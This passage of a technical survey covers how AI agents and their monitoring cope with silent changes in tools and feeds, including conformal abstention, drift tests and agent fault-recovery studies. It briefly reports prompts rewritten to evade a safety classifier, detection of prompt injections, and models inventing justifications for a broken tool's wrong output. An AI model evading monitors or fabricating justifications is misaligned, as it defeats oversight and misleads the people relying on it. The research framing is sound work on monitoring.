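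Abstention can also reduce the computation that learning requires. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021), cited by Liu and colleagues, shows that a learner allowed to abstain on test inputs can be efficient under any covariate shift, provided it can use a suitable subroutine called a reliable learner.

### Weights and the redefined flag

None of these methods corrects a change in what `approved` means. In the earlier example, the records had the same distribution before and after the change, so every weight is exactly 1. The weighted certificate is therefore identical to the old one and still gives a bound of 1.96%, but the actual selective risk is 5.9%. Even exact weights don't help here, because the old error rates no longer apply.

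If the change also alters the mix of records, weighting can make the risk estimate less accurate. Suppose 80% of accepted invoices used to carry the flag, and the agent was wrong on 0.5% of those and 3% of the rest, for an overall risk of 1%. The platform then flags more invoices automatically, and the flagged share rises to 95%. Weighting gives 0.95 · 0.5% + 0.05 · 3%, so the estimated risk falls to about 0.6%. If half of the newly flagged invoices should not be paid, the actual risk is about 8%. The estimate is too low because weighting increases the share of flagged invoices but still applies their old error rate.

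Rejecting unfamiliar cases doesn't work either, because the affected invoices look like ones the agent has handled correctly many times. Rejection would work only if the record showed which approvals were automatic. Otherwise the buyer needs outcomes from after the change. The methods that adjust the threshold from feedback use these outcomes.

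## Thresholds adjusted from feedback

A system that learns afterwards whether its decisions were right can adjust its threshold without knowing what has changed. It needs no importance weights, and P(Y|X) doesn't have to stay fixed. However, the guarantees hold only on average over long runs of decisions. They also depend on outcome data that may arrive late, cover only some cases, or come from the feed that changed.

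### Adaptive conformal inference

Much of this work builds on adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). A conformal method gives each possible answer a score, which is higher the worse the answer fits the model's prediction. The set C(X) contains every answer whose score is at or below a cut-off, the (1 − α) quantile of the scores of the right answers in past cases. Adaptive conformal inference replaces α in that quantile with a working level α_t and updates it after every case:

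α_{t+1} = α_t + γ · (α − err_t).

Here α is the target error rate, γ is the step size, and err_t is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the level, which makes later sets larger. With a target of 1% and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès use in their experiments, a miss lowers the level by 0.00495 and a hit raises it by 0.00005, so it takes 99 hits to offset one miss.

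After T cases, the average error satisfies

|(1/T) · Σ err_t − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (T · γ).

The proof is short. If the level falls below 0, the cut-off becomes infinite and the set contains every possible answer. A miss is then impossible, so the level rises. If the level exceeds 1, the set is empty, a miss is certain, and the level falls. Since one step is always smaller than γ, the level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all T updates gives

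α_{T+1} − α₁ = γ · Σ (α − err_t).

The left side is bounded, so the number of misses stays close to T · α. The argument makes no assumption about where the cases come from, so it holds for any sequence, including one where the meaning changes partway through.

With γ = 0.005 and both the starting level and the target at 1%, the bound is about 20 percentage points after 1,000 decisions and takes 19,900 decisions to fall to one point. The formula covers deviations in both directions, and the 20 points come from the allowance for too few errors. For too many errors, the same proof gives a limit of (α₁ + γ)/γ = 3 errors above the target, or at most 13 in the first 1,000 decisions. The method stays within this limit by enlarging its sets after errors. After three errors in a row, the next 97 sets contain both "pay" and "send back".

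The limit is looser if the level is high when a change occurs. Suppose 2,000 easy invoices without a miss have raised the level from 0.01 to 0.11. The method then allows up to 23 extra misses instead of 3. A larger step size makes the method react faster but the level less stable.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock volatility, aiming for prediction sets that contain the true value 90% of the time. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, a version with a fixed level failed to maintain that coverage, while the adaptive version's coverage stayed within the variation expected by chance. They report that the adaptive version did well on all 12 stocks they examined.

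*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) also measures the largest deviation from the target in any window of 100 or 250 cases, because a good long-run average can hide a bad month.

The average also differs from selective risk, which is the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong. If the agent acts when the set contains one answer and abstains when it contains both, then, leaving aside empty sets, each miss is a wrong action. The method therefore controls wrong actions as a share of all cases, as conformal abstention does. After the platform redefines `approved`, the agent gets 3.5% of all invoices wrong at its old threshold. It could return to 1% by using that threshold 28% of the time and abstaining on every invoice the rest of the time. Coverage would fall from 60% to 17%, but 5.9% of its decisions would still be wrong.

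### Controlling selective risk online

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents ExAUL, an algorithm that controls selective risk itself. For each question to a language model, ExAUL draws the confidence threshold at random from a list of 1,000. It then makes thresholds with low losses more likely in later draws. Apart from a common scale factor, the loss is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one, and α + 1/√T for an abstention.

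These costs lead to a limit on selective risk. A threshold that always abstains has a total loss of T · α + √T. If the algorithm does nearly as well as the best fixed threshold, its own total can't be much higher than that. Subtracting the cost of its abstentions from both sides leaves

wrong answers ≤ α · (answers given) + a term that grows like √T.

Dividing by the number of answers gives the selective risk. If the system abstains on nearly everything, this division makes the limit on selective risk useless. The questions can follow any pattern and can depend on the algorithm's earlier decisions, but not on its current random draw.

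The guarantee also becomes precise only after many decisions. With 1,000 thresholds, 95% confidence and 60% coverage, the published bound allows selective risk to exceed the target by about 12 percentage points after 30,000 decisions. Reducing that margin to one point takes about 4.4 million decisions.

The experimental results were closer to the target than that, though not always below it. Lee and colleagues mixed two sets of questions in streams of 60,000, with a target of 10%. GPT-5.4's selective risk was 7.0% when a fifth of the questions came from the harder set and 13.8% when four fifths did. In a simulated conversation of 15,000 rounds, it fell to about 11%, compared with 19% without abstention. The algorithm still approached the target when the researchers replaced the confidence score midway, as an update to a hosted model might do, but it took longer and abstained more.

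Even a perfect guarantee on the running average would allow a bad period after a good one. Suppose the invoice agent has made 10,000 payments with 1% errors, its target is 2%, and the redefined flag then raises its error rate to 5.9%. The running average stays below 2% for another 2,564 payments, about 151 of them wrong. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) sets a stricter goal for language models that choose among options. Selective risk should stay below the limit in each successive regime (a period with its own data distribution). However, the method needs a labelled batch to adapt, and that batch may arrive only after the regime has ended.

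ExAUL also uses no information about an input except its confidence score, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. If the buyer learns that payments to certain suppliers were wrong, the algorithm can raise the threshold for all suppliers but not for those suppliers alone.

*Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) combines online conformal prediction with reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error. The method adjusts the threshold and the agents' policy together to reach a chosen reliability level at the lowest cost.

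### Late outcomes

A buyer may not learn that a payment was wrong until weeks later. El Halabi and Brandt study adaptive conformal inference when each outcome arrives τ decisions late. Their version in effect runs τ separate sequences, each updated from every τ-th decision. This makes the bound in the example above τ times as large, so with a delay of 30 decisions, the bound takes 597,000 decisions to fall to one percentage point.

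Keeping a single threshold and updating it whenever an outcome arrives gives a much better bound. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, show that the deviation is then at most

B/(η · T) + (d_max + 1)/T,

where the scores lie between 0 and B, η is the step size, and d_max is the longest delay. With B = 1, η = 0.005 and a delay of 30, about 23,000 decisions are enough. Both figures are worst-case limits, so they don't predict how much better the second method would do in practice.

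Neither method can adjust the threshold before the first outcome arrives. If the buyer receives 1,000 invoices a month and outcomes take a month to arrive, the agent makes about 35 wrong payments under the redefined flag before the threshold starts to change.

Late feedback does more harm when the delay depends on whether the agent was right. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that a guarantee for monitoring a conformal system still holds when labels arrive late, as long as the delays don't depend on whether the system was right. Invoices may well violate this condition. Suppose staff confirm correct payments within ten days but find duplicates only in a quarterly audit. For most of the quarter after a change, the feedback would then make the agent look better than it is. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) allows delays of up to D rounds but discards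 any later feedback, which for this buyer could exclude most of the errors.

Following up every pending case may also cost too much. Wang and Simeone consider an operator who can track at most K cases at a time and loses the outcomes of the rest. Their method picks cases to track at random and gives each outcome more weight the less likely it was to be observed. Without this weighting, the cases it failed to track could bias the threshold. The deviation from the target then shrinks like

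(d_max/T)^(K/(K+1)).

With 100,000 decisions and a maximum delay of 100, this expression is 0.032 for K = 1 and 0.0024 for K = 7, compared with 0.001 when the operator tracks everything. These values omit constants, but they suggest that a clerk who follows seven payments at a time can learn nearly as much as one who follows a hundred.

### Outcomes for only some cases

An agent that leaves an invoice untouched may never learn whether paying it would have been safe. When the model does answer, ExAUL uses the outcome to update every threshold that would have given the same answer. If the model answers with a score of 0.9, for example, the outcome updates every threshold up to 0.9. With 1,000 thresholds, this makes the regret bound about 32 times smaller. After an abstention, the algorithm can infer only that higher thresholds would also have abstained, so it has to draw a lower threshold occasionally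 to find out whether that one has become safe.

With deferral, the problem can be reversed: a clerk gives the right answer on deferred invoices, but nobody checks those the agent pays. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study this situation. In each round, their system either outputs a set or asks for the right answer, but never both. It asks at random with probability T^(−1/3) and uses the answers to estimate how every threshold would have performed. Expected set coverage is at least

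β − (2 · √(ln |M|) + 1) / T^(1/3),

where β is the level the operator picks, |M| is the number of thresholds, and rounds with a question count as failures. For 100,000 cases and 32 thresholds, the system asks about 2,150 questions, and the guarantee is about 10 percentage points below β.

Skalse and colleagues prove that choosing questions adaptively, such as by asking only when the model is uncertain, can't improve the guarantee for the worst possible sequence, though it may help on more regular data. Asking only when the model is uncertain could do harm under the redefined flag, because the affected invoices have high scores and the system would rarely ask about them.

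The method was tested on a monitor that sorts prompts to a language model into one safe class and 13 risk classes. The monitor's classifier was right on 78.5% of ordinary prompts but only 59.1% of prompts rewritten to evade it. The method received about 5% of the labels and came fairly close to adaptive conformal inference, which received all of them and produced smaller sets at similar set coverage. But one setting with 64 thresholds gave sets of about three classes on the rewritten prompts, with 72.1% set coverage, so an agent that acts only when the set contains a single class would often abstain.

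The agent's own policy also affects the data it learns from. If the agent stops paying new suppliers, later outcomes come mostly from old ones. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) use weights to correct for these changes as the policy evolves. Their guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it becomes accurate only as the data grow. It covers changes in the mix of inputs (covariate shift), but not changes in the right answer for a given input.

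### Outcomes from the feed that changed

The reported outcome may also be wrong. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) counts the cases in which the reported error indicator differs from the true one. If this happens in G of T cases, the reported and true error rates can differ by as much as G/T. Adaptive conformal inference brings the reported rate to its target, but not necessarily the true rate.

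Suppose the buyer treats a payment as correct unless the platform later marks the invoice as disputed, and the platform never marks automatically approved invoices this way. The agent's reported error rate then falls from 1% to 0.9%, while the true rate rises to 5.9%. These reports would not justify raising the threshold, and a method that adjusts it from them might lower it.

Automated evaluators can cause a similar problem. In the main experiments by Lee and colleagues, a smaller language model judged whether answers were correct. It agreed with human annotators on 91.7% of about 4,300 responses. The 8.3% disagreement rate is large compared with risk targets of 5% and 10%.

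### Random audits and trial actions

Having a clerk audit a random sample of paid invoices by asking colleagues about them avoids most of these problems and helps reveal that the flag was redefined. The results come promptly and don't depend on the flag or on who complains. If each audit costs €40, auditing 5% of the 600 invoices the agent decides each month costs €1,200 a month.

Such a small audit adjusts the threshold slowly because it finds few errors, an average of 0.3 a month before the flag was redefined and 1.8 a month afterwards. Each error found must count 20 times to represent the unaudited invoices, so with γ = 0.005 a single error would lower the working level by about 0.1. A smaller step size would prevent such large jumps but slow the adjustment further.

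Audits can also support a new certificate. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses randomly sampled labels to compute an upper bound on selective risk within a recent window of cases. The bound is anytime-valid, so it holds even if the operator checks it after every label. It does not cover cases after that window.

At €40 per check, certifying an error rate below 2% would cost at least €5,960, because it takes at least 149 invoices with no errors. Repeating the original certificate, which used 600 invoices, would cost €24,000. The redefined flag adds €14,700 in losses per 1,000 invoices, so for this buyer, with 1,000 invoices a month, repeating that certificate monthly would cost more than the change does. A buyer with 100,000 invoices a month would need the same number of checks but could lose a hundred times as much, so the audit would be well worth its cost.

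An agent can learn about the cases on which it abstains through trial actions, in which it occasionally acts anyway and observes the result. The system of Dang and colleagues does something similar when it chooses among experts. Suppose the agent pays 8 of the 400 invoices it would normally leave, and each payment has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. At €500 per error, the expected loss is €800. Checking the same eight invoices before payment costs €320 and provides the same information if the checks are accurate.

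Trial actions therefore make more sense when nobody can determine the right answer without acting and a mistake does little harm or can be reversed. The buyer could limit them to small invoices, but the results wouldn't show whether large ones are safe. A trial payment still needs an independent check afterwards, because a supplier who is paid for goods that never came has no reason to complain.

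## Statistical tests for silent change

Statistical tests can alert the operator that something has changed, so that someone looks for the cause. Adjusting a threshold from feedback limits the damage from a change but gives no such alert. Some tests compare the records an agent reads or the outputs it produces, while others use the order in which cases occur or the agent's errors. No test that uses only the records can detect the redefined `approved` flag, because in that example the records look the same before and after the change.

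### Comparing old and new batches

A two-sample test checks whether a batch of old cases and a batch of new ones could have come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does this for a single number per case, such as the confidence score. If F_old(z) and F_new(z) are the shares of old and new cases at or below z, the test statistic is the largest gap between them:

Z = max_z |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|.

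With m old and k new cases, an alarm that triggers when the gap Z exceeds 1.63 · √((m + k)/(m · k)) has a false-alarm rate of about 1%. With 1,000 old invoices, the gap must exceed 0.24 if there are 50 new ones and 0.07 if there are 1,000. The update that raised the agent's coverage from 60% to 80% creates a gap of at least 0.20 at the threshold, so the test would often miss it with 50 new invoices and almost certainly detect it with 1,000.

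The choice of which measurement to test matters as much as the sample size. Suppose the records include approval times, and the new rule cuts these from hours to a second for a tenth of accepted invoices. A KS test on approval times would show a gap of about 0.10, which is large enough to detect with 1,000 new invoices. The same test on the confidence scores would not detect the change.

When cases have many features, the operator can run one KS test per feature with a Bonferroni correction. The operator can also use the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the two batches' averages after a transformation that exposes differences beyond those in the ordinary means. A permutation test then repeatedly shuffles cases between the batches and counts how often the shuffled batches differ by at least as much as the originals. Both methods work without labels, but neither shows whether a change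 is harmful.

### A fall in coverage

Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, build a detector from selective prediction. It uses a counterpart of Selection with Guaranteed Risk that bounds coverage instead of errors and therefore needs no labels. If the system accepts a of m old cases at threshold θ, the lower bound on its true coverage is the smallest b for which

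Σ C(m, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ ≤ 1 − δ, with the sum running from j = 0 to a.

If the true coverage were below b, the probability of accepting more than a cases would be less than δ. For the invoice agent, with 600 of 1,000 accepted and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 56%. The detector works as follows:

1. Pick ten target coverages and use the old cases to find a threshold θ_j and a bound b_j for each.
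2. For each window of k new cases, compute the coverage at all ten thresholds.
3. Average the shortfalls below the ten bounds, counting a shortfall as zero wherever coverage is above its bound.
4. Raise an alarm if a t-test finds that the average is significantly above zero.

The experiments used ImageNet photographs, which the researchers rotated, shrank, blurred with noise or replaced with unfamiliar images. With a standard ResNet50 network and windows of 10 images, the detector's AUROC was 0.78, against 0.61 for KS tests on the network's outputs. With 50 images, the detector reached 0.95 and the KS tests 0.87. With 500 images, the KS tests reached 0.99. The detector is also much faster because it stores only ten thresholds and ten bounds. In a simulation with a million old cases, the detector took about 0.0005 seconds per check, and the KS tests took 95 seconds.

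Its false-alarm rate is only approximate, because the t-test treats the results at the ten thresholds as independent observations although they come from the same images. The detector also ignores rises in coverage, so it would miss the update that raised the invoice agent's coverage to 80% and its selective risk to 4.5%. It would miss the redefined flag too, because coverage stays at 60%.

### Hosted models behind a fixed name

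A provider can change a hosted language model without changing its name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded its Claude models' responses. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

One detector uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. The model divides each token's raw score by the temperature τ, a setting that controls randomness, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose two tokens are tied and a small update raises one score by 0.01. At τ = 1, that token's probability rises only from 50% to 50.25%. At τ = 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a model that used to alternate between two answers now almost always gives the same one.

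The researchers find such prompts by sending very short random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce different answers. They sample each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference, then three times at every later check. The detector averages the difference from the reference over five prompts because one isn't enough. When a prompt has two equally likely answers, three samples will all match a quarter of the time.

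The method reached an AUROC of 0.90 on nine small open models that the researchers had deliberately altered. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best earlier method that also used only output text scored 0.61 at that cost and reached 0.88 only at $67 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The provider's public changelog confirmed one of them: Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. The researchers counted a change as lasting only if the difference stayed below a cut-off for at least four days and then above it for at least four days. A buyer who followed this rule would wait four days to confirm a change.

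The method found no usable prompts for more than a fifth of the 131 inexpensive services tested, and it can't work where the provider hides the start of the model's output. It also shows only that the model has changed, so the buyer would still have to find out whether the new version handles invoices worse. *You've Changed* (2025) takes a simpler approach, applying KS tests to features of the generated text such as word count and the share of long words. It reports that these tests can distinguish different models and reveal subtle prompt injections (hidden instructions in a prompt). The buyer would need to use the same prompts each time, since a new mix of invoices would also change the text.

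### Betting against exchangeability

If an operator repeats a test with a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises above 1%. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated data with no change and recomputed an ordinary 90% confidence bound as the data arrived. The share of runs in which the bound had failed at least once quickly passed 10%.

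Conformal test martingales allow continuous checking. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, describe them as a gambler's capital. Each new case gets a score, such as the difference between the right answer and the model's prediction. Its conformal p-value is the share of cases so far with a lower score, with ties broken at random. If the cases are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The gambler starts with capital of 1 and multiplies it after each case by

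1 + ε · (p − 0.5),

where ε is −1, 0 or 1 and the gambler picks it before seeing p. For uniform p-values the average factor is exactly 1, so no strategy makes a profit on average. Ville's inequality then states that the capital ever reaches c with probability at most 1/c. An alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being false, however often the operator checks. After a change, the p-values might cluster around 0.1. With ε = −1, each would multiply the capital by 1.4, and 14 such cases would take it from 1 past 100.

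Vovk and colleagues tested this on wine-quality ratings, switching from white wines to red. The median delay was 55 red wines with a neural network as the predictor and 156 with a support vector machine. The fastest score, with a median delay of 29, measured how far each wine's chemistry was from the training data and did not use the ratings. Such a score would quickly detect new kinds of invoices but not the redefined flag. Growth can also stop before an alarm, because the test ranks later red wines against a history that already contains many red ones.

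A late change can take longer to detect because the capital tends to shrink while nothing changes and must recover before it can reach 100. In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) construct an example in which the delay is at least about 9% of the number of cases before the change. To reduce this delay, they start a new bet at every case with a small share of the initial capital and add up the capital from all the bets. If the shares total at most 1, the limit on false alarms still holds.

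If a change comes after T cases, the leading term of the new method's detection delay is log T / D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution is from the old one. In the paper's example, D is about 0.041. For a change after 10,000 cases, the formula gives a delay of 227 cases, compared with 900 for the old method. For a change after a million cases, the delays are 340 and 90,000. These figures are large-sample approximations. The theory also assumes that cases are independent and follow one distribution before the change and another after it, so an ordinary month-end rush of invoices could trigger an alarm.

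### Changes that raise the error rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas test for a rise in risk instead of any departure from the old data. Their procedure first computes an upper bound U on the old risk from labelled cases. As new labels arrive, it updates a lower bound L_t on the new risk, and it raises an alarm when

L_t > U + ε,

where ε is the increase the operator will tolerate. L_t is valid at all times simultaneously, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. The labels may arrive late, and the operator doesn't need one for every case. When the data keep drifting, however, the test tracks the average risk since monitoring began, so a long good period can hide a later rise. Starting a new test at every case removes that problem, but the guarantee then covers only the average time until a false alarm.

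*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines martingales with importance weights. One martingale monitors only the inputs. When it detects a change in their mix, the main martingale, which also uses labels, starts correcting for that change. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, the method diagnoses a concept shift. If both do, it diagnoses a covariate shift too severe to correct. That second diagnosis could mislead the buyer if the platform's new rule changed both the meaning of the flag and the share of invoices that carry it.

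Prinster and colleagues compared the two approaches on concept shifts in three datasets, with a label for every case. The table gives the average number of cases before an alarm.

| Dataset | Martingale | Risk tracking | Martingale with restarts | Risk tracking with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

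The first two methods limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. The versions with restarts allow an average of one false alarm every 20,000 cases, and under that weaker guarantee the gap between the approaches nearly disappears on two of the datasets. Both depend on labels, and a buyer who audits 30 payments a month would need about four to six months to collect 116 to 190 of them.

### An audit of 100 payments

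Suppose a clerk audits 100 randomly chosen accepted payments, and the buyer raises an alarm at four errors. If the selective risk is p, the probability of an alarm is

1 − Σ C(100, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ʲ, with the sum running from j = 0 to 3.

If the risk is still 1%, the test raises a false alarm 1.8% of the time. If the risk has risen to 5.9%, as it did after the flag was redefined, the test catches the change about 85% of the time. Lowering the limit to three errors would catch the change 94% of the time but raise the false-alarm rate to 8%.

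At €40 per check, the audit costs €4,000, while the redefined flag costs the buyer €14,700 a month. A monthly audit would be worth its cost if such changes were common or tended to last.

The 1.8% is correct only if the old risk was 1%. The certificate shows only that the risk was below 1.96%, and at 2% the audit would raise an alarm about 14% of the time. The audit can also miss small changes. If the new rule affected only one accepted invoice in a hundred, the risk would rise to about 1.5%, and the audit would detect this only 6% of the time.

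Repeating the audit every month for a year raises the chance of at least one false alarm from 1.8% to 20%. The buyer can avoid this by treating each audited payment as a bet, with a starting capital of 1. Each error multiplies the capital by 5.9 (5.9%/1%), and each correct payment multiplies it by 0.95 (94.1%/99%). If the risk of error is 1%, the average factor is 1, so a buyer who raises the alarm when the capital reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one. Four errors in the first 53 audited payments are enough to trigger the alarm. If the risk is 5.9% from the start, the alarm takes an average of between 81 and 112 audited payments.

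This test detects a change much more slowly after a long period without one. After 1,000 audits at a 1% error rate, the capital would typically have shrunk so much that detecting a rise to 5.9% would take about 650 more audits. The buyer could reset the capital to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but would then have to accept occasional false alarms.

### Disagreement between models

Labels are expensive, so some detectors use disagreement between models as a sign of errors. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* introduces Detectron, which trains additional classifiers to disagree with the deployed one on new inputs. If they can disagree with it much more often on new inputs than on old ones, the test signals a harmful shift. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) evaluates this approach with batches of only 10 to 50 patients from a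 heart-disease dataset.

Training new classifiers for every check is slow and requires the old training data. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid both with a method called D3M:

1. Train a network whose last layer produces a distribution over raw scores instead of fixed ones.
2. Draw many batches of old inputs. For each batch, sample several alternative sets of predictions and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the network's main predictions.
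3. Compute the same maximum for each new batch, and raise an alarm if it exceeds the (1 − α) quantile of the old values.

If nothing has changed, each check has a false-alarm rate of about α. In tests on medical records and images, Nguyen and colleagues report low false-alarm rates on harmless shifts and detection rates competitive with other methods. Their guarantees depend on assumptions about the kind of shift. The method also needs access to the network's last layer, which a buyer using a hosted model usually doesn't have.

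This approach fails when an existing field changes meaning, because the alternative models learned to rely on the flag from the same old invoices. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) acknowledges the general limit that, without labels, such a test can identify only covariate shift.

### False alarms across many dependencies

An agent may rely on dozens of tools and feeds. If the buyer runs 40 independent tests a day, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is

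1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%.

That amounts to about 120 days a year with a false alarm. If the buyer ran a €4,000 audit on each of those days, the average cost would be about €1,300 a day, or €40,000 a month, which is far more than the redefined flag costs.

A Bonferroni correction would lower each test's false-alarm rate to 0.025%, which would limit the chance of any false alarm to 1% a day even if the tests aren't independent. The tests would be less sensitive, so a typical test with a roughly normal statistic would need about 1.8 times as much data to keep an 85% chance of detecting a given change. With martingales, the buyer could raise each alarm threshold from 100 to 4,000. The chance that any of the 40 martingales ever raises a false alarm would then be at most 1%, and an alarm would take about 1.8 times as long if the capital grew at a steady rate.

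These calculations also assume that each test has the false-alarm rate its designer intended. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) simulated 17 agents and monitored changes in their written reasoning. They found that a common way of setting the alarm threshold, splitting the reference data in half, triggered warnings for about 90% of the unchanged agents in the highest risk tier because of a mismatch in sample sizes. Calibrating the threshold with the same procedure as the live test eliminated these warnings. A buyer can check for this fault by running all 40 tests on past data from a period with no known changes and counting the alarms.

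## What current agents do when a tool changes

Statistical tests alert the operator after many cases, but the agent reads every response as it arrives. When a tool changes, the agent might notice that something is wrong, abstain from acting, or recover by finishing the task another way. In experiments that measure these abilities separately, an agent can be good at one and poor at another.

### Noticing a wrong result

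In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five language models, including GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5, arithmetic problems with the output of a broken calculator. The calculator showed no error message, but its answer had a wrong digit, the wrong sign or the wrong order of magnitude. The models often copied the wrong number and made up a justification for it. In the worst case, accuracy fell 47% below the best result without a calculator.

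A short warning that the tool could be wrong helped most of the models. When the models also reasoned step by step, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%. But these models could often get the right answer by doing the sums themselves, while the invoice agent can't work out on its own whether an employee checked an invoice.

Kraishan studied longer tasks in simulated environments such as travel booking and share trading. The study tested a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model from each of three families (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3). In each faulty run, one tool call failed or returned a wrong value, and later calls worked normally. Another language model then used the agent's next message to classify whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. This classifier was not told which runs contained a fault, and its labels matched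 a human's on 85.9% of the 92 runs both labelled.

| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Correct result | 26.8% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Explicit error | 91.3% |

The type of explicit error made almost no difference to the agents' scores, which were between 91% and 92% for timeouts, missing tools and rejected parameter names, although each calls for a different response. The agents reacted far more reliably to error messages than to the content of results.

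The 58.8% probably overstates how often the agents noticed the wrong value, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of runs with a correct result. If they raised unrelated concerns equally often when the value was wrong, they noticed the wrong value in about 44% of those runs, or (58.8 − 26.8)/(100 − 26.8). This estimate is rough because the study used only 24 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the 58.8% is 46% to 71%.

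Some of these values, such as a fuel level higher than the tank could hold, also contradicted other information. The redefined `approved` flag doesn't contradict anything else in the invoice record.

Kraishan also tried telling two Claude models to check after every tool call whether the result was what they had expected. They flagged 59.6% of the wrong values with this instruction and 60.6% without it. One possible reason for the contrast with the calculator experiment is that the models there had to judge a single number, while the Claude models had to spot a problem in the middle of a longer plan. Also, only the models in the calculator experiment were told that the tool could be wrong. Kraishan's result covers one instruction and one model family, so another wording might still work.

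### Recovering after a fault

Kraishan measured recovery by comparing the final state of the environment after a faulty run with its final state after a separate, fault-free run by the same model. Language models vary from run to run, so this comparison needs a baseline. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

| Fault | Ended in the same state as a fault-free run |
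|---|---|
| None | 63.3% |
| Wrong value | 60.4% |
| Timeout | 59.6% |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2% |
| Missing tool | 39.9% |

Without the baseline, all four faults would look harmful. Compared with it, only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery.

The 60.4% after a wrong value may overstate how well agents handled the fault. The fault changed only what the agent read, so an agent that misread a bank balance could give the user a wrong figure and still leave the environment in the right state. The invoice agent's payments, by contrast, depend directly on the flag it reads. The fault it faces is also permanent, whereas Kraishan's tools returned to normal after a single call.

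Noticing a fault and recovering from it were only loosely related. Agents recovered in 55.6% of runs where they treated the result as a problem and in 55.7% of runs where they did not. Within a single type of fault, agents that noticed the problem recovered somewhat more often, though part of that difference reflected which models noticed more. The overall rates don't show this small effect because wrong values were both the hardest fault to notice and one of the easiest to recover from.

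The reasoning models treated a faulty result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the non-reasoning models, but changed their next action 10.4 percentage points more often. The two groups recovered about equally often, so a buyer can't assume that a reasoning model would be more careful with a suspicious invoice.

Kraishan describes two earlier studies. ToolMaze, a benchmark in which agents can reach a goal through alternative tools, found that recovery fell most when faults produced no explicit error, and attributed this to agents trusting corrupted outputs too much. PALADIN trained agents on examples of tool errors and raised their recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%. Those were execution errors, so the result doesn't show that training helps with silent changes.

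Agents may also persist when they should stop. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, used a system called ProEvolve to build successive versions of a simulated online shop. They first added functions, then added shortcuts, and finally removed some tools. The table compares the original shop with the version after the removals. Success is the share of steps in a customer's request that the agent completed.

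| Model | Success, original shop | Success, after removals | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 45% | 8.1 → 20.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 37% | 4.7 → 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 53% | 46% | 6.7 → 7.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 59% | 36% | 9.5 → 7.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 43% | 45% | 3.6 → 3.9 |

After tools were removed, GPT-5 made two and a half times as many calls and achieved less, which Li and colleagues attribute to repeated attempts to use the missing tools. Each version of the shop had its own tasks, so some of the differences may be due to the tasks rather than the removals.

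When agents also received a record or summary of their work on an earlier version, most models made fewer calls but completed no more of the task, and some completed less. An agent's memory of how a tool used to work can therefore be a disadvantage after a change. A summary that reads "flagged invoices are safe to pay" would now be wrong, but it would still make the invoice agent faster and more confident.

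### Abstaining when something is wrong

*AgentAbstain* tests whether agents stop when they should. Liu and colleagues ran 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail. In one task the agent has what it needs and should act, but in the other the changed detail makes the action wrong or unjustified, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification.

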